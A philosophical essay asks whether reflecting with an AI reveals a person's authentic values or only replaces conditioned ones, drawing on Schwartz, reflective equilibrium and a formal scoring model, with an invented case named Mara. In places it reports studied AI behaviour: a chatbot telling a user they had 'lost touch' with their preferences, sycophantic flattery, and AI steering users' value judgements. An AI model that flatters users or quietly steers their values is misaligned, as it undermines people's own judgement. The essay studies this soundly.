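# Can Reflection with an AI Reveal a Person's Authentic Values, or Does It Only Replace One Set of Conditioned Values with Another?

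## What is claimed when an AI conversation is said to reveal someone's values

AI-assisted reflection is a conversation in which an AI system questions, tests or rewords what a person says they value, and the person then states those values again. People hold such conversations with general-purpose chatbots and with systems that researchers have built for the purpose, and some say afterwards that they have found what they cared about all along. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports an early trial in which a chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about their values. Participants felt they understood better afterwards what mattered to them.

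Saying that a conversation with an AI made someone clearer about their values is a fairly modest claim. Saying that it *revealed* a value adds that the person already had the value but had overlooked or misdescribed it, and that talking made them aware of it. It can also imply that the value is truly their own and that it is a good one to have.

### Values, preferences and stated values

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Much recent research on AI and personal values uses this definition. Values are more general than norms or attitudes, which usually concern a specific act or object. One person's values differ from another's in how they are ranked. Nearly everybody gives some weight to both success and friends, for example, but deciding whether to leave town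 for a promotion shows which matters more to them.

Schwartz sorts ten basic values into four higher-order groups, which form two opposed pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (concern for other people, near and far). He arranges the values in a circle, and a person who acts on one value tends to act against those opposite it. He illustrates this conflict with achievement, which he defines as personal success through competence that others recognise, and benevolence, which he defines as care for the people one deals with often. Someone pursuing their own success is likely to neglect others who need help.

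The scoring of his questionnaire brings out how far this is a theory of ranking. The revised version covers nineteen narrower values with three items apiece, and respondents rate each item from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, scored it in the usual way, relative to each person's own average:

centred score = mean of the value's three items − mean of all 57 items

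A person's nineteen centred scores therefore add up to zero, so they cannot all rise after a conversation. If the score for close ties goes up, at least one other score must go down.

These scores measure value priorities, the relative weight a person gives to different values at a given moment. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) distinguishes these momentary priorities from a person's broader value hierarchy, which generally changes over years. The shift it measured after short AI conversations had mostly receded one task later. Someone can therefore sincerely rank their values differently after an hour without any change in the broader hierarchy.

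A preference is narrower than a value because it concerns particular options, such as one job over another or Tuesday over Thursday. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how conversations with the chatbot Claude may weaken people's hold on their own judgement, makes the same distinction. It describes values as deeper guiding principles and preferences as operating only in specific instances. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish the two by the reasons behind a choice. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for the kind of talk they hope to have. Both are criteria, but only the quiet counts as a value, because it relates to something they cherish.

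That account comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, and it divides values more finely than Schwartz's. It treats a value as a pattern of attention in a certain kind of choice, so "honesty" covers several values, such as qualifying a claim to fit the evidence or speaking from the heart when it feels risky. On this definition, someone who says "I always valued this" must have practised that habit of attention, whereas a broad goal can stay in a person's ranking for years while they do little about it.

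Stated values, finally, are what a person says matters to them when asked, before any challenge. These statements can be wrong. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, holds that values rarely influence everyday decisions consciously and that people become aware of them mainly when a choice sets one against another. If so, a good conversation could reveal values a person had not noticed. But a gap between what people say and what they value can also have ordinary causes. In the study by Yun and colleagues, five of the twenty participants preferred an AI's chart of their values to the chart from their own questionnaire answers. One of the five admitted that she had misread some questions, and another attributed her cautious answers to a Korean habit of choosing the middle of the scale. Correcting such answers is useful, but it does not mean the person has discovered a value they were unaware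 of.

### How a session runs

The AI begins by asking what matters to the person. People tend to answer a bare question like this with slogans, and Klingefjord and colleagues designed their chatbot to get past these slogans. If someone offered "Defund the Police" as a value, it asked about meaningful choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them.

Next the AI looks for conflicts with other things the person has said or done. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues had rated care for nature at 5 out of 6. An AI rated it at 2 for her, based on about a month of her casual chats. She accepted the gap as a sign that she cared a lot but didn't do much about it.

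The next stage is a hard case, in which a person cannot satisfy two values at once. Rahman and colleagues open their paper with a typical one, in which someone could take a better-paid job in another city but their partner prefers to stay. If Schwartz is right that conflict makes people aware of their values, a person is most likely to notice what they care about at this stage. The choice of example also matters most here, because a different dilemma would have brought a different pair of values into conflict.

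After the hard case, the AI proposes a new wording of the value and asks whether the person accepts it. In the 2024 trial, this was a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a list of what the person attends to when choosing by that value. If the person approves of the wording on reflection, philosophers call this endorsement. If the wording also fits the person's other judgements and background beliefs, after some adjustment between them, the result approaches what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

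An AI can do all of this without recommending anything and still strongly influence the outcome. Rahman and colleagues gave their models a prompt that named no values and instructed them not to advocate any, recommend an action or settle the dilemma, but they point out that a model in that role still selects which considerations to raise and how long to dwell on them. The chatbot in the study by Yun and colleagues was less restrained. Instructed only to chat like a good friend, it told one participant "you've lost touch with your own preferences". A person who accepts that diagnosis has a reason to discount what they previously believed about themselves. An AI can also be pulled in the opposite direction, towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

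### An invented example: Mara

In a hypothetical case, Mara tells an AI that career advancement matters most to her, although she has twice turned down a promotion. Her parents praised only achievement.

In the craft version of her story, the AI asks about the refusals. Mara says that the new post would have left her less time for the work she is good at and for people she is close to. The AI asks whether she would accept a senior title in return for work she would be ashamed to put her name to and evenings away from her friends. She says no at once. The AI suggests that close ties and good craft may matter more to her than advancing. After forty minutes she agrees that they matter most, and adds that they "always did".

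In the advancement version, Mara starts from the same place and the AI asks about the same refusals, but this time it asks whether she was afraid of failing. She remembers that she was. The hard case is a less able colleague who takes the post and becomes her manager, and the thought stings. The AI suggests that she wants to advance as far as her ability allows and has been afraid to admit it. Mara accepts this with relief. She says that advancement is her real value, and she now holds to it more firmly than she did before the conversation.

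Neither AI had to lie. Schwartz notes that any behaviour typically has implications for more than one value, and her two refused promotions fit a love of craft, a fear of failure, or a poor opinion of the manager she would have worked under. Her upbringing doesn't settle the question either. It suggests that advancement is a *conditioned* value, one explained by upbringing, culture or reward rather than by her own assessment of reasons. But she may have thought about ambition for herself at some point and found it good, and her love of craft also has causes, which nobody in the story asked about. A value is *authentic* if it is her own in the sense that matters for self-government, and philosophers disagree about what that sense is.

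The wording is also ambiguous. In Schwartz's scheme, close ties clearly fall under benevolence, but good craft is harder to place. Skill that others recognise counts as achievement, while making things for its own sake looks closer to self-direction, his value of independent thought and creation. So part of Mara's apparent change of heart in the craft version might be a new name for what she had been calling advancement.

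### Why "always did" fits every account

On the uncovering view, good reflection finds values the person already had. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues treat values as something each person must discover for themselves. They cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore people's ability to sense what they value.

On the replacement view, the values a person holds after reflecting with an AI are only the product of a different influence. Mara first adapted to the answer her parents rewarded, then to the one the AI rewarded with attention and well-phrased replies.

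On the articulation view, putting values into words partly forms them, within limits set by what was already there. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, describes something similar in the stories people tell about themselves, which often take shape as they are told, with the listener's questions drawing out some experiences and leaving out others.

Each view can explain why Mara says "always did" in the craft version. If the uncovering view is right, she says it because it is true, and the refused promotions were early signs. If the replacement view is right, the AI has changed how she remembers her past as well as what she values. She now remembers the refusals as acts of loyalty to her work because the AI described them that way. If the articulation view is right, she had long felt some unease about promotion and some pleasure in a job well done, but had never settled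 how these ranked against her ambition. Once she has words for a love of craft, she applies them to those old feelings, and it seems to her that the feelings had always meant this. The same three explanations apply to the advancement version, with the fear of failure in place of the love of craft.

A report supports one explanation over a rival only so far as it is likelier under the one than under the other. In odds:

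(odds of uncovering against replacement, after the report) = (odds before) × P("always did" | uncovering) / P("always did" | replacement)

If Mara would say "always did" about as readily in either case, the fraction is close to one and the odds hardly move. Her answer is still slightly informative, because "I never cared about this until today" would have been harder to reconcile with the uncovering view. But every account predicts the answer she gave.

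Mara may always have cared about advancement, craft and friends, but she cannot always have ranked advancement both first and below the other two. At least one of the two versions of her is therefore mistaken about her own past, though both feel the same recognition. An invented case can only show that this is conceivable, and experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

An AI's account of a person's values may change how that person sees himself. In a chatbot study by Yun and colleagues, one participant rated the importance of his country being secure and stable at 5 out of 6. The AI gave him a 2 because it judged that he didn't think about the subject, which had simply never come up in his chats. After reading this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true", and seemed to drop his own answer. Yun and colleagues count this as automation bias, trusting a machine's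 output over one's own judgement, and warn that an AI's portrait isn't verified by a participant's sense that it fits. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which discusses the same study, goes further and describes the AI as reshaping how participants saw themselves.

Osler adds a point from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen about why such moments persuade. Understanding something brings a small jolt of pleasure, and people who feel it tend to stop inquiring, whether or not they have understood anything. Nguyen was criticizing the tidy numbers of step counters and rankings. A neat sentence about what one has always valued could plausibly have the same effect, though Osler does not test that.

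### Three questions that run together

"Did the AI reveal Mara's values?" bundles up three questions, and an answer to one need not answer the others.

One is about *prior existence*, or whether the value was there before the conversation. Evidence from before the conversation bears on this, such as what she chose, what she regretted and what she told friends. The answer may be a matter of degree, as the articulation view implies.

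Another is about *ownership*, or whether the value is now hers. A value can be old without being hers in the relevant sense, as is suspected of Mara's ambition. A new value can also be entirely a person's own. Someone who becomes a parent at forty may acquire a devotion they didn't have before, and it would be odd to call it borrowed just because it is new. Sharma and colleagues tie ownership closely to whether the person already held the value. They define an inauthentic value judgement as one that is untrue to the person's values. In their example, someone senses that a forest matters, and an AI pressures them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override it. The example is persuasive because it stipulates what the person valued beforehand, which is exactly what is in doubt in Mara's case.

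The remaining question is whether the value is a good one to have, which is separate from whether it is the person's own. Many people will like the Mara of the craft version better and may therefore feel surer that the AI found the real her, but the story doesn't support that inference. A person can accurately discover that they have always wanted power over others, and that value can be wholly their own. Klingefjord and colleagues did ask about something like worth, and they kept it separate from a value's history. Their participants judged which of two values was wiser for a given situation, where the wiser value is the one that, once a person has learned to choose by it, leaves them no need for the other. A value can pass that test on the day someone first meets it. A good value may also not be the person's own. Sharma and colleagues hold that an AI that puts its own value judgements in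 place of the user's risks disempowering them, however good its intentions, and that would apply to an AI that had talked Mara into kindness.

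## Reflective equilibrium, the method behind the claim

Mara's session loosely follows a method that philosophers have used since the 1950s. A person starts with judgements they already make, looks for general principles that would explain them, and revises whichever side seems weaker until the two agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and adds that anyone who uses examples to argue for a principle is probably using it. The method describes how reflection could make a person's values coherent. Whether reflection could also reveal values they already had depends on how one interprets the method.

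### From rules of reasoning to principles of justice

Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), though he didn't call it that. He asked what could justify the rules of induction, which is reasoning from cases people have observed to cases they haven't. He answered that people test rules and inferences against each other. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. Goodman granted that this is circular but thought the circularity harmless.

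John Rawls did something similar for ethics. In a 1951 article, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", he proposed collecting the moral judgements that competent people make under good conditions and looking for principles that would account for them. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gave the method its name. In the book, Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically by the end of the process, because an appealing principle can lead someone to give up judgements that conflict with it.

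Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium, and Norman Daniels developed the distinction in a 1979 paper. The two differ mainly in how much a person's judgements may change. To reach narrow equilibrium, a person finds the principles that best match their initial judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. To reach wide equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about subjects such as psychology and society, and they may revise any of their initial judgements. Rawls wanted the person to consider every principle that might plausibly fit, but doubted that anyone could. In practice people compare a few familiar views, so any equilibrium they reach is only partly wide.

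### The steps, worked on Mara

Rawls designed the method for judgements about justice, but it applies fairly easily to Mara's judgements about her own life because it starts from whatever the person actually accepts.

Mara first has to filter her judgements. Rawls keeps only *considered* judgements, which a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. If Mara told her employer in an appraisal that advancement matters most to her, with a pay rise depending on the reply, that statement would not count, but it would if she also said it to a friend on a quiet evening. In the advancement version of her story, the thought of a less able colleague managing her stung. A strict reader of Rawls would set that reaction aside because she was upset, although it may be among the more telling things she reported.

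Suppose three judgements survive: that advancement comes before everything else, that she was right to refuse the two promotions, and that she should keep getting better at her job.

Next she needs candidate principles. She already has "Advancement comes first" on her list, and in the craft version the AI suggests "Good craft and close ties come before advancement." She tests both on cases, such as the senior title that would come with work she'd be ashamed of. The craft principle implies that she should refuse the title, which she does at once. The advancement principle seems to imply that she should accept it.

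To restore agreement, she could abandon the advancement principle, keep it but add an exception for shameful work, or decide that her quick refusal was squeamishness and withdraw it. In reflective equilibrium, she works out what else she would have to give up or revise under each option, then chooses for herself the one she finds most convincing.

Finally, Mara brings in background theories, such as the psychological claim that children whose parents praise only achievement often overstate, as adults, how much they care about it. If that is true, it counts against her stated ranking. To prevent circular arguments, Daniels added an independence constraint to this step. A background theory supports a principle only if the theory's own support comes from something other than the judgements the principle already explains. If Mara blames her ambition on her parents only because she has come to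 prefer craft, that explanation adds nothing to the case for craft. She would need separate evidence, such as a memory of losing interest in prizes whenever her parents weren't watching.

### Describing a capacity or deciding what to think

Rawls described what the method achieves in two ways, which have different implications when someone claims to have discovered a value. In 1974 he called the method "a kind of psychology". On this account, the principles that fit a person's considered judgements represent the moral conception they already have. He had earlier compared the task to describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from a bad one without being able to state the rule, and a linguist who works out the rule has found one they were already following. In a 2003 essay on Rawls, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls this the descriptive reading.

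On the other reading, which Scanlon calls deliberative, a person uses the method to make up their mind. They ask which principles and judgements they have most reason to accept, and the equilibrium is their answer.

The two readings differ on what to do when a principle fits a person's judgements perfectly. Suppose everything Mara has chosen, including both refusals, fits the principle "do whatever the people around me will admire". On the descriptive reading, she is finished and has learned something unwelcome about herself. On the deliberative reading, she can dislike the principle and start changing her judgements. She would not have found the values she ends up with by describing how she had judged before. Rawls wrote in 1971 that people may want to change their judgements even when a principle fits them perfectly, though he cut the passage from the 1999 revised edition.

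So only the descriptive reading promises discovery. It also assumes that her judgements have a settled pattern, and that questioning her leaves the pattern roughly as it was. Wide equilibrium challenges both assumptions because it deliberately exposes her to arguments that are new to her. Michael DePaul accepts that the method can end in something like a conversion, with beliefs that are discontinuous with those the person started from. Kai Nielsen, another defender of the method, thought people have to create a consistent set of moral beliefs, and denied that there is a hidden structure, like a deep grammar, to uncover. Catherine Elgin stays closer to the person's initial commitments, presuming in their favour unless there are good reasons against them, because a set of beliefs can cohere merely through "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations".

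François Schroeter describes a variant without principles. He thinks the core of the method is helping people turn inarticulate hunches into explicit beliefs that they can then endorse or revise, as Socrates did for his pupils. Most conversations with a chatbot are probably closer to this than to the search for a theory. But a hunch can become more definite in more than one way, so dropping the principles doesn't by itself make the result a discovery.

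A user who says an AI helped them *find* their values is relying on the descriptive reading. If they say instead that it helped them work out what to care about, they need only the deliberative reading and are claiming much less about their past.

### A formal model

Critics have long complained that "agreement" and "equilibrium" are metaphors. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced them with a formula. In their model a topic is a fixed list of sentences with known logical links between them. A person holds some of the sentences as commitments and adopts a few as the principles of a theory. The model scores every possible pairing of commitments and theory:

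score = (weight₁ × account) + (weight₂ × systematicity) + (weight₃ × faithfulness)

The weights add up to one. *Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments, *systematicity* how much the theory implies for the number of principles it uses, and *faithfulness* how far the commitments still respect those the person started with. With N for the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations separately:

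account = 1 − (mismatches ÷ N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences the theory implies)²

faithfulness = 1 − (starting commitments dropped or denied ÷ N)²

A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as one mismatch. A sentence that the theory implies but the person hasn't adopted counts as 0.3 of a mismatch. A theory's implications include its own principles. Adding new commitments doesn't reduce faithfulness to a person's starting views; only losing some of those views does.

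Mara's case can be worked out by hand using four sentences: "advancement comes first", "craft and close ties come first", "I was right to refuse" and "I should keep getting better at my job". She starts out accepting all but the second. We assume that the craft principle implies that she was right to refuse and that she should keep improving, and that it rules out the advancement principle. The advancement principle also implies that she should keep improving, but it leaves open whether she was right to refuse, since the new post might have been a poor route to advancement.

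Three positions could score highest. Mara can keep everything she started with, but then her theory needs two principles, because "advancement comes first" doesn't explain the refusals. She can adopt the craft principle and deny that advancement comes first. Or she can keep only the advancement principle and stop believing that she was right to refuse. Her theory matches her commitments exactly in all three positions, so account is always 1. The table compares the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use in their illustrations (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity, 0.10 for faithfulness) with a version that swaps the weights for systematicity and faithfulness.

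| Mara's position | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with faithfulness at 0.10 | Score with faithfulness at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, with two principles | 0.9375 | 1 | 0.966 | **0.994** |
| Craft and close ties come first | 1 | 0.9375 | **0.994** | 0.966 |
| Advancement comes first, refusals no longer defended | 1 | 0.9375 | **0.994** | 0.966 |

If faithfulness has a high weight, Mara keeps everything she brought to the conversation, in a slightly untidy set of values. If it has a low weight, she does better to give something up for a simpler theory, and giving up her ambition or her defence of the refusals scores equally well in the model. These two outcomes roughly match the two versions of her story. Beisbart and colleagues report the same kind of tie in one of their examples, where the starting commitments fit two incompatible principles equally well.

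The method doesn't fix the weights. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether they should be part of the method, vary with the topic or be up to the individual. They use this point to answer Richard Brandt's complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, arguing that it is conservative only if faithfulness is weighted heavily. I think the point matters more for the claim of discovery than for the question of conservatism, because a person who reports having found their real values has usually decided, without noticing, how much of their old outlook to give up for a neater one.

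 That inference goes beyond the paper, which doesn't discuss personal values at all.

The model also has rules for reaching an equilibrium step by step. The person picks the best theory for their current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The score can't fall, so the process always stops. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points and found that in 95% of cases it stopped at the highest score possible. Of those, 75% were what they call full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

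### Whether different starting points lead to the same place

If reflection uncovered something that was already there, one would expect different routes to lead to it. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested whether this happens in the model. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical links among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting positions, for a total of 26,000 runs. He then analysed only the 13,621 runs that ended in a full equilibrium, reasoning that poor endings would not count against the method.

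Of these, 10,440, or about 77%, could reach only one equilibrium. In the rest, two or more options tied at some step, and the same starting point led to different equilibria depending on how the tie was broken. Different starting points led to the same equilibrium much less often. Freivogel had 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and both led to the same one in 648 pairs, about 27%.

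Reflection did bring views closer together. Only 7% of pairs of starting positions were logically compatible, compared with 31% of pairs of resulting positions. In a further experiment, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting positions on each of 30 sets of links. In a typical set, the hundreds of starting positions that reached a full equilibrium led to only about 22 different equilibria. Yet in every set, each sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and denied in another.

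The weights also affected how often two starting points reached the same result, which was 34% of the time with systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10, but 15% with systematicity at 0.10 and faithfulness at 0.44. So the settings that make people agree more often also let them drift further from where they began. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that agreement between routes will show that a value was already there, because a shared preference for simple theories can produce the agreement by itself.

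These percentages are not estimates for real people, because the simulations used only seven sentences, the sentences had no content, and the simulated people never spoke to one another. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compared four variants of the model and concluded that the results depend too much on the weights and the number of sentences to support a general verdict. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model and found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though every member was certain to reach one. The simulations do establish that a person who follows the procedure without error could still have stopped somewhere else equally good.

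### Objections to the method

Brandt's best-known objection, from 1979, is that a person's confidence in their starting moral judgements is no reason to think them credible, and making them consistent may only produce a coherent fiction. Peter Singer made a version of this objection based on evolution. Most people object to pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, but accept diverting the trolley with a switch so that it kills one person instead. Singer thinks people react differently because our ancestors faced killing at close quarters but never faced switches, and he sees no moral significance in that. In Mara's case, her parents' praise plays the role that evolution plays in Singer's argument.

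Defenders answer that wide equilibrium can accommodate Singer's point, because a person who finds his explanation convincing can treat it as a background theory and discount the judgements it undermines. Singer objected in 2005 that a method able to absorb every criticism is close to vacuous. Scanlon had already granted in 2003 that the charge of emptiness is largely correct, but he pointed out that the method still rules out declaring any class of judgements justified, or worthless, before the reflection starts. For Mara, the defence works only if the relevant explanation comes up. If nobody mentions her parents, she may reach a stable equilibrium based on their preferences.

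In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath take the point further by imagining someone whose considered judgements include the belief that killing at random is morally required. This belief passes Rawls's filter, which restricts the conditions under which people judge but not what they judge, and the person could then carry out every step correctly. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the method is too weak to justify beliefs unless the starting judgements already have some credibility. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, reply that such critics focus too much on the starting point and overlook the method's holistic and social sides. They would drop even Rawls's mild filter and let the process deal with distorted judgements. Carl Knight compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose bad results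 don't discredit scientific procedure. The comparison helps less with personal values, because other scientists can check a result against the world, while Mara has little to check her ranking against apart from more of her own judgements and choices.

Philosophers also disagree about hesitant judgements, which Rawls wanted to discard. Scanlon accepts a modest version of this as a practical compromise, since nobody can account for everything they have ever thought. Joseph Raz, a critic of the method, objected that if the aim is to describe a person's moral capacity, leaving out some of its judgements defeats that aim. Weak judgements may well be rejected during reflection, but that is no reason to exclude them beforehand. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, drops the confidence requirement altogether. He later gave the example of someone with far-right commitments who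 feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. If only confident judgements count, that person never finds out whether a good principle would support the faint ones.

Raz and Knight seem to have the stronger argument about discovery. A value that someone has overlooked will rarely appear at first as a confident judgement. Before her session, Mara might have said that she supposed she liked doing things properly. Rawls's rule would have excluded that remark before anyone proposed a principle. But admitting such judgements is risky, because an interlocutor can easily exaggerate a judgement that is faint and not yet put into words.

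One person may also have several equilibria, either at different times or all at once. Rawls admitted this and said that the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up. Scanlon responds to disagreement between people with pluralism, the idea that two conflicting views can be equally justified, and Freivogel draws a similar lesson from his simulations. Pluralism is a reasonable reply on the deliberative reading, where Mara may have two good ways to go on. It does little for the descriptive reading, because if craft and advancement both fit her judgements after due adjustment, reaching one of them doesn't show that it was hers before.

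Psychological evidence suggests that the route affects people's judgements. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither expertise nor being asked to reflect reduced the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who know about such effects can compensate for them. That may be possible, but the philosophers in the study were about as well prepared to do so as anyone.

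### When an AI chooses the cases, the principles and the order

Rawls imagined a person working through the method alone, aiming to consider the whole range of principles and arguments as an ideal. In AI-assisted reflection, the system usually determines which of these the person sees.

The small model of Mara shows how much can depend on which principle comes up first. With faithfulness weighted at 0.10, craft and advancement tie. If Mara follows the model's own rules, she begins by comparing every possible theory with her starting commitments, and the two-principle theory that keeps them all comes out narrowly ahead. Once she has adjusted her commitments to fit it, a simpler theory with advancement alone scores higher. At the next step she gives up the belief that she was right to refuse, and she stops there, with advancement first.

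Now suppose that an AI suggests the craft principle first, and Mara adjusts her commitments to it before she looks at any alternative. The best way to make them fit is to deny that advancement comes first. When she then compares theories, the craft principle fits her new commitments perfectly, and she stops. She started from the same judgements, used the same weights and made no mistake in either case, so the result changed only because the AI suggested a principle before she had compared the alternatives.

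An AI has a similar influence when it chooses the cases. Cases test a principle only if whoever picks them isn't trying to make it succeed. Alice Baderin has argued that philosophers' judgements about cases fail this requirement because their theories have already shaped them, and she recommends using the public's judgements instead. An AI has the same problem if it forms a guess about Mara and then looks for examples to illustrate it, even if it doesn't intend to steer her. Some philosophers recommend arranging thought experiments in a deliberate sequence, which they call directed reflective equilibrium. A well-chosen sequence may help people see what is at stake, but it also gives whoever arranges it more control over the outcome.

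A principle becomes part of Mara's equilibrium only if she accepts it, and she can reject the AI's wording at any point. But she can only reject what the AI offers, and rejecting it doesn't help her see what the AI left out. An AI could bring her closer to wide equilibrium than she would get alone, since it can produce rival principles and objections faster than she can think of them. In the craft version, it could have asked whether she would refuse a promotion that left her evenings free and her work unchanged. If she would still refuse, a love of craft would no longer explain her refusals, and fear of failing would look more likely.

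## The view that reflection uncovers values a person already has

Mara may never have asked herself whether she would refuse a promotion that left her evenings free and her work unchanged. On the uncovering view, that question can have a true answer before anyone asks it, and a good conversation helps her find that answer. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how people can be wrong about something as close to them as their own values, and what fact about Mara makes one answer true.

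### How people come to misreport their values

Some people lack words for what they value. "Career" is a common answer to the question of what matters in life, but there is no such familiar word for what Mara feels when she has done a job properly. Others have answered under pressure for so long that they no longer notice the pressure, as may have happened to Mara with her parents. People can also have a motive to deceive themselves. Mara has good reason not to dwell on her boredom if she has built her life around a career that bores her, or to tell herself that she never wanted a senior post if she is afraid of failing in one.

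Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, criticises theories built on this idea, but one of his cases shows why the idea is attractive. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but she would reject that passion if she learned that it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. She would reject it because of what she already cares about, without anyone giving her a new value.

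Probably the best argument for the view is that a hidden value can also explain things that happened before the conversation. Mara refused promotions years ago, and a love of craft she already had could explain why, but one that an AI gave her this afternoon could not. A fear of failing could explain the refusals too, so the argument shows that her stated ranking leaves something out, but not what.

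### Rogers on recovering one's own valuing

This kind of mistake is central to Carl Rogers's theory of therapy. *Toward a Modern Approach to Values* (Rogers, 1964) starts with infants, who take food when they are hungry and turn away when they are full, without being told which to prefer. But a child also needs its parents' love, and learns that some wishes bring more of it than others. Rogers describes a boy who senses that his parents prize him more when he thinks of becoming a doctor than when he thinks of becoming an artist. He comes to want medicine above everything. At college he keeps failing chemistry, although a counsellor assures him that he can pass, and he begins to see only in therapy how far he has lost touch with his own reactions.

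Rogers thought a therapist could help by not judging. In a 1959 passage quoted in *More on Congruence*, he distinguishes people who value things based on the evidence of their own senses from people who have come to rely on other people's judgement. A client who no longer has to earn the therapist's approval can go back to relying on their own senses.

He also claimed that clients in such a relationship come to value much the same things, including sincerity, self-direction and close relationships, and that he had seen this in several countries. If so, the clients didn't simply learn these values from their own cultures. But their therapists all responded to them in a particular way, which might also explain why their values were similar.

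In *Values and the Process of Experiencing*, Rogers's colleague Gendlin (1967) distinguished the conclusions people reach about their values from the process of reaching them. This distinction limits how far Rogers's theory supports the uncovering view, because his clients recover a way of valuing rather than particular values. *Fully Functioning Person* reproduces Rogers's list of a healthy person's traits, in which valuing is a continuing process and the self is fluid. Someone could regain the ability to notice her own reactions and then use it to form an entirely new commitment. The student in the story had been ignoring his reaction to chemistry, but that doesn't mean he had valued being an artist all along.

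### What kind of fact a hidden value would be

Philosophers have given more exact accounts, most of which rely on dispositions. Sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. Similarly, Mara might already be disposed to put craft above advancement under certain conditions, even if she has never been in them. Loeb (1995) traces such theories to two intuitions, that a person's good must be connected in some way to what motivates her and that her motives improve when she knows the facts.

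Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), comes closest to describing a procedure. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could affect the desire being tested. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process. He ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, and artificially induced moods. Mara would picture what a senior manager does on an ordinary workday and remind herself that her parents are no longer watching. If her wish to advance faded, it would not count as rational.

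The test can accept a conditioned value or reject a sound one. Her parents might have trained the wish so early and thoroughly that no amount of vivid reflection would weaken it, and it would then pass. Allan Gibbard raised the opposite worry in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). An honest official who dwelt vividly enough on what bribes could buy might begin to want them, but few people would conclude that his honesty had been a mistake.

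Peter Railton replaced the procedure with an adviser. On his definition, quoted in Murphy (1999), a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation fully and vividly informed, and reasoned without error. The definition says "want himself to want" because a fully informed person may not need what his actual self needs. A Mara who knew everything would have no use for a trial month in the senior post, but she might well want the actual Mara to have one. In Railton's example, a homesick traveller named Lonnie craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Murphy points out that Brandt asks for less than Railton does, since the person in Brandt's test has to know only established facts.

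Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, debated a more general form of the idea. Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value, meaning to want to want, if we imagined it as fully as possible. Smith tried to explain how judging an act right seems both to be a belief and to motivate us, when motives consist of desires rather than beliefs. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he answered that to believe something is worth doing is to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational, with no relevant false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires made as coherent as deliberation could make them. Mara can sincerely hold such a belief about what matters most to her and be wrong, much as she can be wrong about how she would behave in a fire.

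These theories describe a fact that could exist before the conversation and that reflection could uncover. It isn't always the fact people have in mind when they say "I always valued this". Clear liquids were good for Lonnie before he knew it, but he didn't value them. Similarly, a disposition to value craft after long reflection may be only a readiness to acquire that value. To count as something Mara already had, the disposition should also have affected how she lived, for example by making her turn down promotions.

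### AI systems designed to draw values out

Lara and Deckers applied this idea to AI in "Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement" (2020). Their assistant would ask users for reasons, supply facts, point out unclear concepts and faulty logic, and remind users of their own limitations, while leaving the conclusion to them. They rejected systems that would make moral decisions for people and systems that would take a person's values as given and calculate what to do. In "Know Thyself, Improve Thyself" (2024), Giubilini and co-authors proposed training a language model on a person's own writing and other personal data. Such a model could identify values the person had shown over the years but not stated, and could track those values as they changed. Its main advantage over an interview is that it doesn't depend on the person's introspection. But Giubilini and co-authors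 also wanted the model to help people decide who to become, which goes beyond uncovering values they already have.

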